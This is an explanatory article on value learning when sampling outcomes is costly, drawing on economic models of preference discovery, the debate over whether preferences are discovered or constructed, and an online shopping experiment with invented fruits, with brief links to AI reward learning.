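# Value learning when some outcomes are never sampled because sampling is costly

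## What has to be learned, and why trying things costs something

Value learning is the process of finding out what is good, or what someone wants, from experience, choices or feedback. Economists use the term for people learning their own tastes, and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers use it for systems learning what people want. In both cases, the learner often has to try an outcome, or ask somebody about it, to learn its value. Each trial uses something up, such as a meal, a fee or an hour of a person's work, so a sensible learner may stop before trying everything, leaving the values of the remaining outcomes unknown, sometimes permanently.

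Suppose a shopper buys one item of food a day. Bread is always on sale, and she knows that a loaf gives her 65 points of enjoyment, a figure taken from the experiment in *Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2019). The shop also has a fruit she has never tasted. Her reward function is the rule that gives every food its number of points. It gives the fruit, say, 70 points, but she does not know this because she has only an estimate of the rule. AI researchers call such a learned estimate a reward model, and they usually fit it to people's comparisons of a system's outputs.

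Her prior is what she believes about the fruit before she first tastes it. Suppose she thinks it is equally likely to be worth 50 or 70 points, so her best guess is 60. Bread is her outside option, which is always available and which she knows is worth 65 points. The opportunity cost of tasting the fruit is the value of the best alternative she gives up, which here is the bread's 65 points.

On a single day the fruit is a bad choice, because she expects 60 points from it and is sure of 65 from the bread. Over several days it can be the better choice. If the fruit turns out to be worth 50, she goes back to bread and has lost 15 points once. If it is worth 70, she eats it from then on and gains 5 points every day. Averaged over the two cases, she loses 5 points on the first day and gains 2.5 on each later day, so she breaks even after two later days and comes out ahead after three. Exploration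 means choosing something partly to learn from it, as she does here.

If she is more pessimistic and thinks the fruit is worth either 40 or 64, she won't taste it however many days lie ahead, because even the higher value is less than that of bread. Her belief may be quite wrong, but she will never find out. Delaney and colleagues report that one of the three of them had expected to dislike celeriac, eventually tried it, and liked it. She might otherwise have gone without it for the rest of her life.

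### Two uses of one term

The economists' sense of "value learning" comes from Braga and Starmer (2005), *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*, who distinguish it from "institutional learning". Institutional learning is about objective circumstances, such as what the fruit costs or how an auction for it works. The shopper could know all of that and still not know whether she likes the taste. Braga and Starmer cared about such things because public bodies use surveys that ask people what they would pay for a public good. Those surveys rest on the standard theory of preferences, which a good deal of experimental evidence seems to contradict.

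In AI, the learner is no longer the person whose values count. A software assistant that does the shopping has no tastes of its own, so it must infer its user's tastes from what she buys and what she tells it. *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018), by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, describes the most demanding version of this project, in which a system learns from human behaviour an explicit function that captures what humans care about, and then maximises it. This resembles inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from someone's behaviour. Much of that work aims only at imitation, which at best matches human performance, whereas ambitious value learning is meant to let the system do better than the people it learned from.

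Shah's version leaves out the cost of sampling to isolate the problem of defining what the system should do. The system may ask a human any number of questions, and may even place the human in simulated environments with false memories to see what they would do. Shah lists practical difficulties that this assumption hides, including that a system may act on its estimate before the estimate has settled, and that it may meet situations unlike those it learned from. Both difficulties return when sampling is costly, because a system that has to stop asking must act on an unfinished estimate, in situations its questions never covered.

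### Whether tastes are found or made

All of this assumes that there is a value to find. The economist Charles Plott defended that idea, which he called the discovered preference hypothesis, in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). Sugden (2024) summarises the hypothesis in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*: each person has coherent preferences but does not always act on them. Biases can influence what people do in an unfamiliar task, but with enough incentive and experience they arrive at "considered choices", which reflect stable preferences they had all along. On this account, the fruit was worth 70 to the shopper before she ever saw it, and she finds that out by eating it.

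Delaney and colleagues cite an experiment by van de Kuilen and Wakker that fits the hypothesis. People who repeatedly chose between gambles without feedback went on violating expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, at the same rate, while people who got feedback violated it less. The results Sugden reports fit less well. When he and several colleagues tested the hypothesis around 2000, violations often persisted after people had repeated the tasks for real money, in some cases in a market.

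The psychologist Daniel Kahneman objected that Plott keeps the rational model wherever it works and uses psychology only to explain the exceptions. He compared this to a science of vision that explains illusions but treats accurate sight as needing no explanation. Psychologists can tell that people use blur as a cue to distance because people overestimate distances in fog. Using this cue also helps explain why people usually judge distance well. Likewise, if experience does lead people to choose well, we still need to explain how.

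On the rival view, people often construct their preferences as they choose or answer questions. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, traces this view to experiments that he and Sarah Lichtenstein began in the 1960s. In one, gamblers on the floor of a Las Vegas casino chose between two bets, using chips worth 25 cents each. The safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets are worth nine chips on average, and the gamblers chose them about equally often. The experimenters later asked each gambler for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot.

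It is hard to say which bet these people preferred. In 1979, Plott and David Grether set out to show that such reversals were an artefact. They listed thirteen possible flaws in the earlier work, but still found the reversals. Later market experiments eliminated them by combining repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A follower of Plott can interpret this as people discovering their preferences, but the penalties might simply have taught them to be consistent, whatever they said first.

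In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) give reason to take the second reading seriously. They asked 55 business students whether they would buy various products at a price made from the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. More than 95% valued the keyboard above a trackball. Their prices were therefore orderly relative to each other, even though the absolute amounts were close to arbitrary.

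A second experiment bears more directly on sampling, because participants had already experienced what they were asked to price. All 132 heard an unpleasant 30-second tone. The experimenters then asked one group whether they would listen again for 10 cents and another whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the smallest payment they would accept for tones of different lengths. These payments averaged about 40 cents in the first group and 60 in the second, and the two groups did not converge over nine rounds.

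Perhaps these people knew exactly how unpleasant the tone was and just didn't know how to put a price on it. In a further experiment that supports this, the starting number changed people's prices but had no detectable effect on how they ranked the tone against annoyances such as missing a bus. But *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2005) reports an effect that does not seem to come from difficulty in setting a price. A professor read a class one minute of Walt Whitman and announced a longer reading. Students were first asked either whether they would attend if paid or whether they would pay to attend, depending on whether the last digit of their social security number was odd or even. Afterwards, 9% of those asked about being paid were willing to come for free, compared with 49% of those asked about paying. The first question therefore affected whether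 students considered an experience they had just sampled good or bad.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to ordinary goods. Ariely and colleagues picked poetry partly because it is ambiguous, and they grant that some experiences are plainly good or bad. Ioannidis and colleagues (2020) used a large sample and failed to shift people's valuations of a bottle of wine with an openly random number. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, finds that a number shown before a judgement has a large effect overall, but a smaller effect or none when the number is random or when people have money at stake. Some of the dispute is also about what "constructed" means. *Values and preferences*, a review article, points out that if a constructed preference is one that changes with context, then all preferences are constructed, because context influences nearly every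 part of a choice.

If Plott is right, the shopper learns at the first bite that the fruit is worth 70 to her, and she would have learned the same on any other day. If tasting the fruit instead partly creates its value to her, that value also depends on the circumstances, such as what somebody asked her just before, and she may then stick to it. The evidence for this is strongest when an experience is strange or hard to judge, as untried things often are. A commenter on Shah's post raised a similar worry, that a person whom a system puts through different simulated lives may come out with different values, so even unlimited sampling might not yield one consistent answer.

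### What a trial costs

The shopper has to give up some bread to try the fruit. The better the bread, the more she gives up, so someone with excellent bread has less reason to try fruit. She would give up nothing if she could learn the taste from a piece of fruit with no size. Delaney and colleagues therefore assume there is a smallest portion that she can learn anything from, which they call a nibble.

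A different kind of cost is the query cost, a fee for asking to see a reward or a human judgement. Suppose the assistant can buy the fruit at any time, but learns how much she enjoyed it only if it pays her 5 points to fill in a form. It could serve her the fruit for years without learning its value, because it pays separately to get the outcome and to see what the outcome is worth.

Someone also has to judge each sampled outcome. This labour costs money, and however much is spent, people have limited time and attention. A person can judge a fruit in a moment, but an expert may need days to judge a long contract or a large computer program. The outcomes that are hardest to judge will therefore tend to get the fewest judgements.

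Finally, trying something can cause irreversible harm. If the fruit may be deadly, tasting it risks the later days in which a good discovery would make up for the first loss. A longer life ahead is then a reason for caution as well as for exploring. A single trial can have all of these drawbacks. A patient who tests a new drug gives up the standard treatment and may suffer lasting damage, while the organisers pay for measurements and doctors spend time reading them.

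### Three things that "incomplete" can mean

When sampling stops early, it is natural to say that the learner's values are incomplete. The word can describe three quite different situations.

A learner who stops trying an outcome whose value she has only guessed also stops learning about it. She is left with an undiscovered preference, a taste she does not know she has but that enough experience of the outcome would reveal. Delaney and colleagues point out that anyone who stops trying new things will make stable choices, whether or not she knows her own tastes, so economists are mistaken to treat stability as a sign that there was nothing to discover. An earlier paper also titled *Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2017) presents a formal model of such a consumer, in which her true ranking has no gaps and only her beliefs about it are wrong.

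Data do not determine a value when two or more reward functions fit everything the learner has observed. More reasoning about the same data will not help, so the learner needs a further assumption or a different kind of observation. The shopping assistant has this problem if it has seen her buy bread every day for a year. Her purchases are consistent with the fruit being worth 64 or 10 to her and, if she has never tasted it, with it being worth 80.

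A person's ranking has a real gap when she prefers neither of two options, does not find them equally good, and would still be undecided if one became slightly better. Because the gap is in the preference itself, it can remain after she has tried both options and learned everything about them. Kahneman described something like it in a 2015 email to Sugden. People choose differently between the same two public programmes depending on whether the description counts lives saved or lives lost. People whom Kahneman and his colleagues confronted with their conflicting answers were dumbfounded, and neither answer seemed truer to them. Kahneman concluded that "completeness fails" in such cases, though he called the observation informal. Unlike these people, who lacked no facts about the programmes, the shopper lacks one about the fruit. If she cannot say how it compares with bread, her hesitation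 alone does not show whether the cause is ignorance, a gap or both.

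## A rational chooser who never tries some goods

Delaney and colleagues model a consumer, Alice, who lacks only experience and is about as good a learner as anyone could be. She still never tries some goods in her life, including some she would have liked. The proofs are in a 2018 draft, which also includes an online experiment. *A Theory of Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2025) presents the theory without the experiment.

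### Alice's shop

Alice has a complete, consistent and unchanging ranking of every bundle of goods she could buy. Her enjoyment of a meal is the sum of what she gets from each item, so she enjoys cheese equally with or without an apple. For each good, a single number determines how much she enjoys any quantity of it. She does not know these numbers at birth, but she has a prior about each, which may be badly wrong. The numbers are a convenience, since *Discovered Preferences for Risky and Non-Risky Goods* (Jacobson, Delaney and Moenig, 2014) made the same conceptual points with rankings alone.

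Alice has the same income and faces the same prices in each period, and she cannot save. Bread is again the outside option. Every other good is available with a fixed probability that does not depend on which other goods are available.

The chooser must eat at least a nibble of a good to learn her taste for it, which she then knows perfectly and never forgets. If she eats several goods at once, she can tell how much of her enjoyment came from each. She learns nothing about one good from tasting another. So her belief about each good is always either her original prior or the truth.

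Most of these assumptions make learning easier for Alice. Real people forget, and they may need several tries before they know whether they like something. Delaney and colleagues reason that if even Alice leaves some goods untried, real people will do worse. But two of the assumptions make learning harder. The nibble gives every trial a cost, and Alice can't learn about one good by trying another.

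### When a taste is worth its cost

Alice cares about later periods, but less than about the present one. Her discount factor, δ, is the weight she gives to enjoyment one period away. If δ is 0.9, a point of enjoyment next period counts as 0.9 points now, and a point two periods away as 0.81. The value of the rest of her life at time t, if she always chooses as well as she can, is

V_t(beliefs, goods on sale) = the maximum, over affordable bundles, of [expected enjoyment now + δ × expected V_{t+1}(new beliefs, new goods on sale)].

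Her choice of bundle determines what she consumes today and may also change what she believes tomorrow. Since she cannot save money, she carries only knowledge from one period to the next.

Suppose a good that she has never tried is on sale, she can afford a nibble, and it looks worse than the alternatives. Let U be the most enjoyment she can expect today if she ignores the future, and U_i the most she can expect if her basket has to include a nibble of good i. Let φ_i be the amount by which knowing her taste for good i would raise the expected value of the rest of her life, measured from next period. She tries the good when

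U − U_i ≤ δ × φ_i.

The left side is what she gives up now, and the right side is the discounted gain from knowing. (The draft's formal lemma has "less than" where the text has "at least as large", which matters only when the two sides are equal.) The gain is never negative, because she can always ignore what she has learned. When she experiments, she buys only one nibble, because a second would cost more and teach her nothing new.

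Suppose Alice's income buys three units of bread, each worth 65 points to her. A fruit at the same price is on sale in a quarter of all periods. She thinks a unit of it is worth 80 points with probability 0.2 and otherwise 50, so she expects 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 50 = 56 points from it. A taste is one unit. Three units of bread give her 195 points, while two of bread and one of fruit give her an expected 186, so tasting the fruit once lowers her expected total by 9 points.

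If the fruit turns out to be worth 50, she goes back to bread. If it is worth 80, she buys three units whenever she sees it and gains 3 × 15 = 45 points each time. The chance that it is worth 80 is 0.2, and the fruit is available a quarter of the time, so her expected gain in each later period is 0.2 × 0.25 × 45 = 2.25 points.

Over an endless life, the discounted gains add up to 2.25 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …), or 2.25δ/(1 − δ), which reaches 9 when δ is 0.8. If Alice's discount factor is 0.9, the gains are worth 20.25 to her, and she tastes the fruit the first time bread is the only alternative. If it is 0.7, they are worth 5.25 and she never tastes it, because the calculation is the same in every later period. In a finite life the sum shrinks as the end approaches, so if she refuses today, she will also refuse later. She needs four later periods to break even without discounting, and six with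 a discount factor of 0.9.

Whether a discount factor of 0.8 is demanding depends on how long a period is. If Alice shops daily, a pleasure two weeks away counts for about 4% of one today, and hardly anyone is that impatient about food. If she is choosing a career and a period lasts ten years, 0.8 is a discount of about 2% a year, and her life contains only a few periods. The theory is therefore more plausible for large, rare choices than for the fruit in its own examples. Delaney and colleagues expect learning to be worst for houses, jobs and life partners, which nobody can try in small amounts.

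### Who learns less, and about what

Alice is less likely to learn when a taste costs more or the later gain is smaller. Delaney and colleagues derive a list of such effects, and the example shows roughly how large they are. Each row below changes one thing and assumes that Alice lives forever.

| Change to the example | Cost of one taste | Expected gain per later period | Lowest discount factor at which she tastes |
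|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 2.25 | 0.80 |
| Income buys six units | 9 | 4.50 | 0.67 |
| Income buys one unit | 9 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Fruit on sale in one period in twenty | 9 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| A nibble is two units | 18 | 2.25 | 0.89 |
| Fruit costs 20% more than bread | 22 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| Bread is worth 70 | 14 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Fruit is worth 110 with probability 0.1, otherwise 50 | 9 | 3.38 | 0.73 |

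Price has the largest effect here. If the fruit costs 20% more than bread, even a fruit worth 80 is only slightly better value, so Alice has little to gain by trying it. If the bread is better, she gives up more to taste the fruit and gains less if she likes it.

A poor Alice gives up the same 9 points to taste a good as a rich Alice does, but she has less money to spend on whatever she discovers. Delaney and colleagues find this troubling, because low income and a short life discourage learning among people who are already disadvantaged.

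In the last row, the fruit's average value is still 56, but the possible values are further apart. This makes tasting it more attractive, because Alice can stop after one bite if the fruit is bad and keep eating it for life if it is good. But if she is averse to risk, she may refuse a good that looks better than bread on average when she is very unsure of it, even though she would buy it if she were certain of getting that average.

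If Alice lives forever, she will almost surely try any good she can afford whose first nibble she expects to be better than bread, because eventually it will be on the shelf with only bread beside it. This can take a while. With nine fruits, each on sale a quarter of the time, a given fruit is the only one there about once in forty periods.

Whether Alice ever tries a good that looks worse than bread can depend on luck. In an example from Delaney and colleagues, she expects little of rhubarb and somewhat more of kumquats. Suppose rhubarb is the fruit in the calculation above and Alice has a discount factor of 0.85. If she finds rhubarb alone, she tastes it. But if she first tries kumquats, finds that they are worth 90, and can buy them in half of all periods, good rhubarb would be useful to her only in the other half. The expected gain then falls to about 1.13, and she would need a discount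 factor of 0.89 to taste rhubarb. She therefore never tastes it, though she would have if she had found it alone on her first day at the shop.

### Settled choices and lasting errors

Alice can change her mind about each good only once, when she replaces her prior with the truth. The number of goods is finite, so she eventually changes her mind for the last time, and from then on she buys the same things whenever she sees the same shelf. Delaney and colleagues (2018) described this as preferences becoming stable. Delaney and colleagues (2025) write instead that choices become stable, which fits the model better because her true preferences never changed.

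Early on, the chooser may appear to contradict herself. For example, she may fill her basket with a fruit she expects to be worth 70 points, find that it is worth 50, and buy bread the next time she has the same options. The chance of such a reversal falls to zero over time, whether or not she learns her tastes.

Her remaining errors can permanently reduce her enjoyment. Suppose the fruit is worth 80 to her and her discount factor is 0.7. She forgoes 45 points whenever it is on sale, an average of 11.25 per period, or about 5% of the enjoyment she could have had. Delaney and colleagues argue that her expected loss never grows, because she learns about other goods and experiments less. They also prove that there are priors for which the loss does not fall to zero, but we cannot tell from the theory alone how common or how large such losses are. They measure the loss against an Alice who already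 knows all her tastes. Given what the actual Alice believes, she makes no mistake by not trying the fruit, since she would give up 9 points for gains that she values at 5.25.

Delaney and colleagues also argue, without a formal proof, that Alice becomes more pessimistic as she learns. Suppose her guess about each fruit is equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 too low, and she tastes every fruit she thinks is better than bread. She will taste every fruit worth 90 and none worth 30, whichever way she errs. Among fruits worth 70, she tastes those she thinks are worth 80 and corrects her mistake, but she doesn't taste those she thinks are worth 60, so those guesses stay too low. Her errors about fruits worth 70 therefore average zero at first and −5 once she has stopped exploring. The same happens with fruits worth 60, but her pessimism about them does no harm because bread really is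 better.

The argument assumes that Alice's guesses scatter around the true values and that she treats each guess as correct. Suppose instead that her probabilities are accurate, so that of the fruits she gives a one in five chance of being worth 80, one in five are. She decides whether to leave a fruit alone based on her beliefs about it, not its hidden value, so the fruits she leaves are worth, on average, what she expects. She then has no pessimistic bias, but she still misses out, because one in five of these fruits that she passes over would have been worth 80 to her.

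### Smaller tastes and longer lives

If Alice could learn from a smaller nibble, she would give up less with each taste, while a discovery would be worth as much as before. If a tenth of a unit were enough, she would lose 0.9 points by tasting the fruit, and she would taste it with any discount factor above 0.29. With a hundredth of a unit, that threshold would fall to 0.04. The patience she needs approaches zero as the nibble shrinks, so with a small enough nibble she would try every good that she thinks has some chance of beating bread.

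However, the loss from a nibble is not enough by itself to stop Alice from trying the fruit. She bears that loss once, whereas the gain recurs in every later period, so if she lived for ever and were patient enough (δ close enough to 1), the total gain would exceed any fixed loss. She would then taste the fruit even if a nibble were a whole meal. For her to stay ignorant permanently, each trial must involve some loss, and there must be a limit on how much the future counts, either because she discounts it or because she dies.

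Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, analyse a person who can give up reward now for information that may raise it later, over an endless future with discounting. The person's beliefs settle down, but not always on the truth. Complete learning is optimal in some cases, and incomplete learning is optimal in a class of examples they construct. Economists therefore knew by 1988 that a rational learner may stop before reaching the truth. Delaney and colleagues go too far when they write that two older theories are cases of complete learning because a trial in them can be as small as one likes. The newer theory adds an account of which tastes go undiscovered, and in which people.

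Aghion, Bolton and colleagues (1991), in *Optimal Learning by Experimentation*, find that the local shape of the payoff function, such as its smoothness, is crucial to whether the learner ever reaches the best possible payoff. Shape might matter because, on a smooth curve, a small step away from the current choice can show which direction is better while losing little payoff. Alice cannot take such steps, because she learns nothing until she takes a full nibble, which teaches her everything.

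### When one good is informative about another

Alice is assumed to learn nothing about pears from tasting apples. Delaney and colleagues say that dropping this assumption could help her, because each taste would inform her about more goods, or hinder her, because she would also have to learn how the goods are related.

The bread-and-fruit example gives another reason for doubt. Suppose Alice tries a close relative of the fruit because it looks better than bread. With probability one third she likes it and raises the chance that the fruit is worth 80 to 0.5. Otherwise she dislikes it and lowers that chance to 0.05. (The average is still 0.2.) If she likes the relative, she expects 65 points from the fruit, the same as from bread, so she gives up nothing by tasting the fruit and does so however impatient she is. If she dislikes the relative, she expects to lose 13.5 points by tasting the fruit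 and to gain 0.56 per later period, so she tastes it only if her discount factor is at least 0.96.

With a discount factor of 0.7, Alice would never have tried the fruit, and the relative reduces her chance of missing a fruit worth 80 from 20% to about 3%. With a discount factor of 0.85, she would have tried the fruit anyway and missed nothing, but now a bad relative puts her off, so she also has a 3% chance of missing a fruit worth 80. She is no worse off on average, because she also avoids many bad tastes, but she learns less about what she likes.

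*Preference discovery and experimentation* (Cooke, 2017) describes a real case of this with antidepressants. The drugs' effects vary between patients, but drugs in the same family tend to affect similar patients similarly. When one drug fails, the doctor expects less from the whole family and may not try another drug in it that would have worked.

In these cases, information spreads because somebody believes in advance that two things are alike. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, show that it can also spread between things a person has consumed together. Their consumer notices only her total enjoyment of a meal, with some random error, and estimates each item's contribution by ordinary regression. Suppose she has eaten each of four goods once alone, and has also eaten good 1 with good 2, good 2 with good 3, and good 3 with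 good 4. She now eats good 1 alone again and enjoys it one point more than she expected, so she raises her estimate of it by 0.38 points. She then gives good 1 more of the credit for the meal it shared with good 2, and lowers her estimate of good 2 by 0.15. By the same reasoning, she raises her estimate of good 3 by 0.06 and lowers that of good 4 by 0.03.

Della Lena and colleagues prove that her estimates converge on her true tastes only if her meals keep giving her information about every good and every mixture of goods. If she always ate bread and jam in equal amounts, she would learn the value of the pair but not the best split between them. If she stops eating a good altogether, she never learns its exact value. This kind of spillover also can't help her value a fruit she has never eaten, because it occurs only between goods that her past meals connect.

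This consumer never weighs the cost of a trial, because a seller or an online platform chooses the bundles for her. The seller can also stop her from learning while she keeps eating. If she overrates one item by 10 points and underrates another by 10, a bundle with equal amounts of both gives her, on average, the enjoyment she expected, so she has no reason to revise either estimate. Alice would still learn, because she can tell the items apart by taste.

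### How experimentation shows in choices

If Alice buys only bread, we cannot tell whether she knows how much she likes the fruit. To find out which choices would reveal this, Cooke considers people who choose both something to consume today and a menu to choose from tomorrow.

One of Cooke's examples is a commuter who knows the bus, has never used Uber, and thinks she would probably like the bus better. If she will walk to a new job tomorrow whatever happens, she takes the bus today. If she will choose between the bus and Uber again tomorrow, she takes Uber today. Today's rides are the same in both cases, so she must be switching because she can use what she learns. Cooke defines experimentation by this pattern, in which a person's ranking of today's options reverses when she will have a choice tomorrow instead of a fixed outcome. An observer can apply the definition without knowing the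 person's payoffs or beliefs.

In the model behind the definition, a pair is worth the expected enjoyment of today's item plus δ times the expected enjoyment of tomorrow's best choice, given what today's item has taught. Tomorrow can stand for many later periods, so δ may be larger than 1. Suppose δ equals 1, Alice consumes one unit a day, and both bread and fruit will be on tomorrow's menu. Tasting the fruit lowers her expected enjoyment by 9 points today and raises it by 0.2 × 15 = 3 points tomorrow. She therefore takes the bread whether tomorrow's choice is fixed or open, and her choices do not reveal that she is unsure of her tastes.

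If Alice's bread were worth only 58 points, tasting the fruit would lose her 2 points today and bring an expected gain of 0.2 × 22 = 4.4. She would then take bread when tomorrow's food is fixed and fruit when she can still choose it. Cooke proves that this method always works in his model: if someone is unsure how much they would enjoy a thing, there is some alternative of known value that they would pass up to try it as an experiment. The lowest such value also shows how much they expect to enjoy the untried thing. Alice would experiment if her bread were worth more than 56 points and less than 60, so she expects 56 from the fruit.

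Outside a laboratory, an observer can rarely change the value of someone's bread, but people differ in how much future they have to plan for. Cooke imagines a doctor with two depressed patients who have identical symptoms. One will come back regularly, so the doctor can change the prescription later, and the other will probably never return. If the doctor gives them different drugs, we might infer that the returning patient's drug is partly an experiment.

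## An experiment with 646 people and ten unknown fruits

In February 2018, Delaney and colleagues had people play a shopping game much like Alice's for real money. They recruited players in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and published the results in the journal *Experimental Economics* in 2020.

### The game

The shop sold bread and ten fruits with made-up names, all at a price of 1. Bread was always available and gave 65 points a unit. For each player, the software drew each fruit's value at random from the whole numbers between 50 and 80 and kept it fixed throughout the game. Five of the fruits had a one in four chance of being available in any round, and the other five had a one in two chance.

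Players did not know what the fruits were worth, but they saw a "starting guess" for each. This was the true value plus a random number between −25 and 25 for some players and between −49 and 49 for the rest. A fruit worth 70 could therefore have a starting guess from 45 to 95 in the first group, or from 21 to 119 in the second. Once a player bought a unit of a fruit, the software replaced its starting guess with the true value.

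The researchers also varied the length of the game (10 or 20 rounds) and the income per round (3 or 6), which made eight groups of 71 to 95 people. A thousand points were worth a dollar, and the average player made $4.80, plus 50 cents for filling in a questionnaire. Tasting even the worst fruit instead of bread cost only 15 points, or 1.5 cents.

Delaney and colleagues invented the fruits because people already have tastes in real food, which are hard to observe, and they tire of eating the same thing. In the game, the researchers knew exactly what each player was missing.

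Of the 1,252 people who signed up, 646 finished. Another 547 stopped before making any choices, and Delaney and colleagues think server faults cut most of them off. Random faults would do little to bias the results. The 59 who left partway are a greater concern because they may have been less patient than those who finished, but there were few of them.

### Which guesses deserve a taste

A guess below 65 is often not a reason to buy bread. Suppose the noise is 25 and the screen shows a guess of 55 for a fruit. The true value then lies between 30 and 80, and since no fruit is worth less than 50, this one is equally likely to be worth any whole number from 50 to 80. The average is 65, so a player who cares only about the current round should be indifferent between this fruit and bread. The same is true of every guess from 55 to 75, because each is consistent with the full range of values. With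 the larger noise, it is true of every guess from 31 to 99.

With rounds still to come, a player should test even lower guesses, and Delaney and colleagues work out how low she should go. Let K be the number of units of the fruit that she could buy in later rounds, on average. This is the chance that the fruit is on sale, times her income, times the number of rounds left. She should test the fruit if its guess is at least

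64.5 − σ + √(240.25 − 240 × K / (1 + K)),

where σ is the size of the noise. For a fruit that is on sale half the time, with an income of 3 and 19 rounds left, K is 0.5 × 3 × 19 = 28.5. With noise of 25, the threshold is then 64.5 − 25 + 2.9, or about 42. In the last round K is zero, the square root is 15.5 and the threshold is 55.

We can check this with a guess of 43. The fruit is then worth between 50 and 68 points, or 59 on average, which is 6 less than bread. Three of the 19 possible values beat bread, by 1, 2 and 3 points, so knowing the fruit's value gains her an average of 6/19 of a point for each unit she could buy later. Over 28.5 units that comes to 9 points, more than the 6 she expects to lose by tasting, so she should taste the fruit. With a guess of 42, she would expect to lose 6.5 points by tasting and gain only 4.75 later, so she shouldn't taste it.

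Both thresholds are therefore below 65. The drop from 65 to 55 occurs because low guesses tend to be too low, and has nothing to do with exploration. The further drop from 55 to 42 reflects how much exploring now is worth in the remaining 19 rounds.

The formula tends to overstate the benefit of exploring. It assumes that only bread and this one fruit will be on sale later, but a player who already knows some good fruits has less to gain from finding another. It also assumes that the player knows the values range from 50 to 80. Delaney and colleagues told players that each guess was the true value plus or minus a random number, and someone who knew only that would have no reason to raise a guess of 55.

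### What people tried

By round 20, players had tried about 87% of the fruits on average, or between eight and nine of the ten. The table gives the main results that Delaney and colleagues report for the end of each game.

| At the end of the game | 10 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Had tried every good | 15.9% | 50.2% |
| Had tried every fruit better than bread | 25.9% | 57.9% |
| Had tried every fruit with a guess above 65 | 59.4% | 89.3% |
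| Had done so, but missed a fruit better than bread | 35.5% | 32.8% |
| Had tried every fruit above the formula's threshold | 33.4% | 66.2% |
| Had done so, but missed a fruit better than bread | 12.7% | 12.4% |
| Efficiency in the last round | 90.7% | 95.4% |

Some players in the short game never had the chance to try every fruit. A fruit with a one in four chance of being on sale in each round has a 5.6% chance of not appearing in ten rounds. With five such fruits, about a quarter of these players would never have seen at least one of them. In the long game, this would happen to fewer than 2% of players.

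As the theory predicts, players were less likely to try rare fruits, fruits with low guesses and fruits with attractive alternatives. Other things being equal, ten extra points on a guess made a player about 7 percentage points more likely to have tried the fruit when the noise was small, and about 4 percentage points more likely when it was large. Players thus sensibly gave less weight to less reliable guesses. More noise made them more likely to try fruits with low guesses and less likely to try those with high ones, and the effect changed sign at a guess of about 65, the value of bread.

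Players with higher incomes also tried more fruits. Of those with an income of 6, 36.1% tried every fruit, compared with 27.0% of those with an income of 3. This is weaker support for the theory than it seems, because players who spend haphazardly would also try more fruits with six coins than with three. They would also try more fruits in a longer game, and try common fruits more often than rare ones.

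A better test of whether people explored on purpose is to compare the two game lengths at the same round. Up to round ten, the two groups had equal practice and differed only in how many rounds they had left, so they should have behaved alike if nobody was looking ahead. Players in the long game tried new fruits slightly faster and had tried more by round ten. But in the first round they had tried fewer of the fruits on sale, which Delaney and colleagues say they cannot explain. The formula gives little reason to expect a large difference in that round, since the threshold for a common fruit is about 42 in the long game and 44 in the short one. The comparison therefore provides some evidence of deliberate exploration, but not strong evidence.

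### Plain mistakes

In 21% of all their choices, the players bought a fruit when they knew that a better one was next to it, which Alice never does. Most of these mistakes were small (in 64% of them the better option was ahead by less than ten points), and they became rarer with practice. Neither curiosity nor dislike of risk can explain these mistakes, because the players already knew both values.

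Delaney and colleagues also count how often players bought the basket that was best according to the numbers on the screen. Players did so in 61% of rounds overall. In the last round, when they no longer had any reason to explore, they still did so only 65% of the time in the short game and 69% in the long one. Some of their other choices may have been sensible. Suppose a player with small noise has to choose between a fruit she knows is worth 70 and an untried one with a guess of 74. The untried fruit is worth 65 on average, so she is right to take the first, but her choice counts as a departure from her beliefs.

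Players also contradicted their own earlier choices. Delaney and colleagues count a reversal when a player buys more of A than of B after doing the opposite when both were on sale. From the sixth round on, reversals became rarer as the game progressed. The theory predicts this decline, but careless purchases also cause reversals, so players getting better at the game may explain some of it.

### Low guesses that nobody corrects

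The guesses were accurate on average at first, with a mean error of −0.2 points. By the end, the mean error across all fruits was −2.9 points in the short game and −2.0 in the long one. Guesses for fruits that players had still not tried by round 20 were 15.34 points too low on average, the pessimistic bias that Delaney and colleagues expected.

The players may not have been this pessimistic. Delaney and colleagues treat the number on the screen as the player's belief, but a player who knows the range of values can correct for the noise. With noise of 25, a fruit with a guess of 45 is worth between 50 and 70, so such guesses are 15 points too low on average. She might correctly expect 60 points from the fruit and still leave it untried. The −15.34 measures how far the uncorrected guesses were from the truth, which is her own error only if she took them at face value.

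### How many players were stuck

If a player has tried everything that looks worth trying but has missed a fruit that is better than bread, she may never try it. Delaney and colleagues call such a player a candidate for persistent welfare loss. The number of such players depends on what looks worth trying.

Under the first definition, a player has finished exploring when she has tried every fruit with a guessed value above 65. About a third of players had finished in this sense but were still missing a fruit better than bread. Under the second definition, she must have tried every fruit with a guessed value above the formula's threshold, and only about an eighth of players had finished while still missing a better fruit. Neither share differs significantly between the two game lengths.

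Delaney and colleagues say the first definition fits people who ignore the value of information and the second fits people who take full account of it. But they count people at the end of the game, when information has no value left and the formula's threshold has risen to 55 (or 31 with the larger noise). By then the two definitions differ only in how the player interprets a guess. People in the smaller group had tried every fruit that a good statistician would have tried in the last round for its immediate payoff alone. The larger group also includes people who had passed over fruits because they took low guesses literally.

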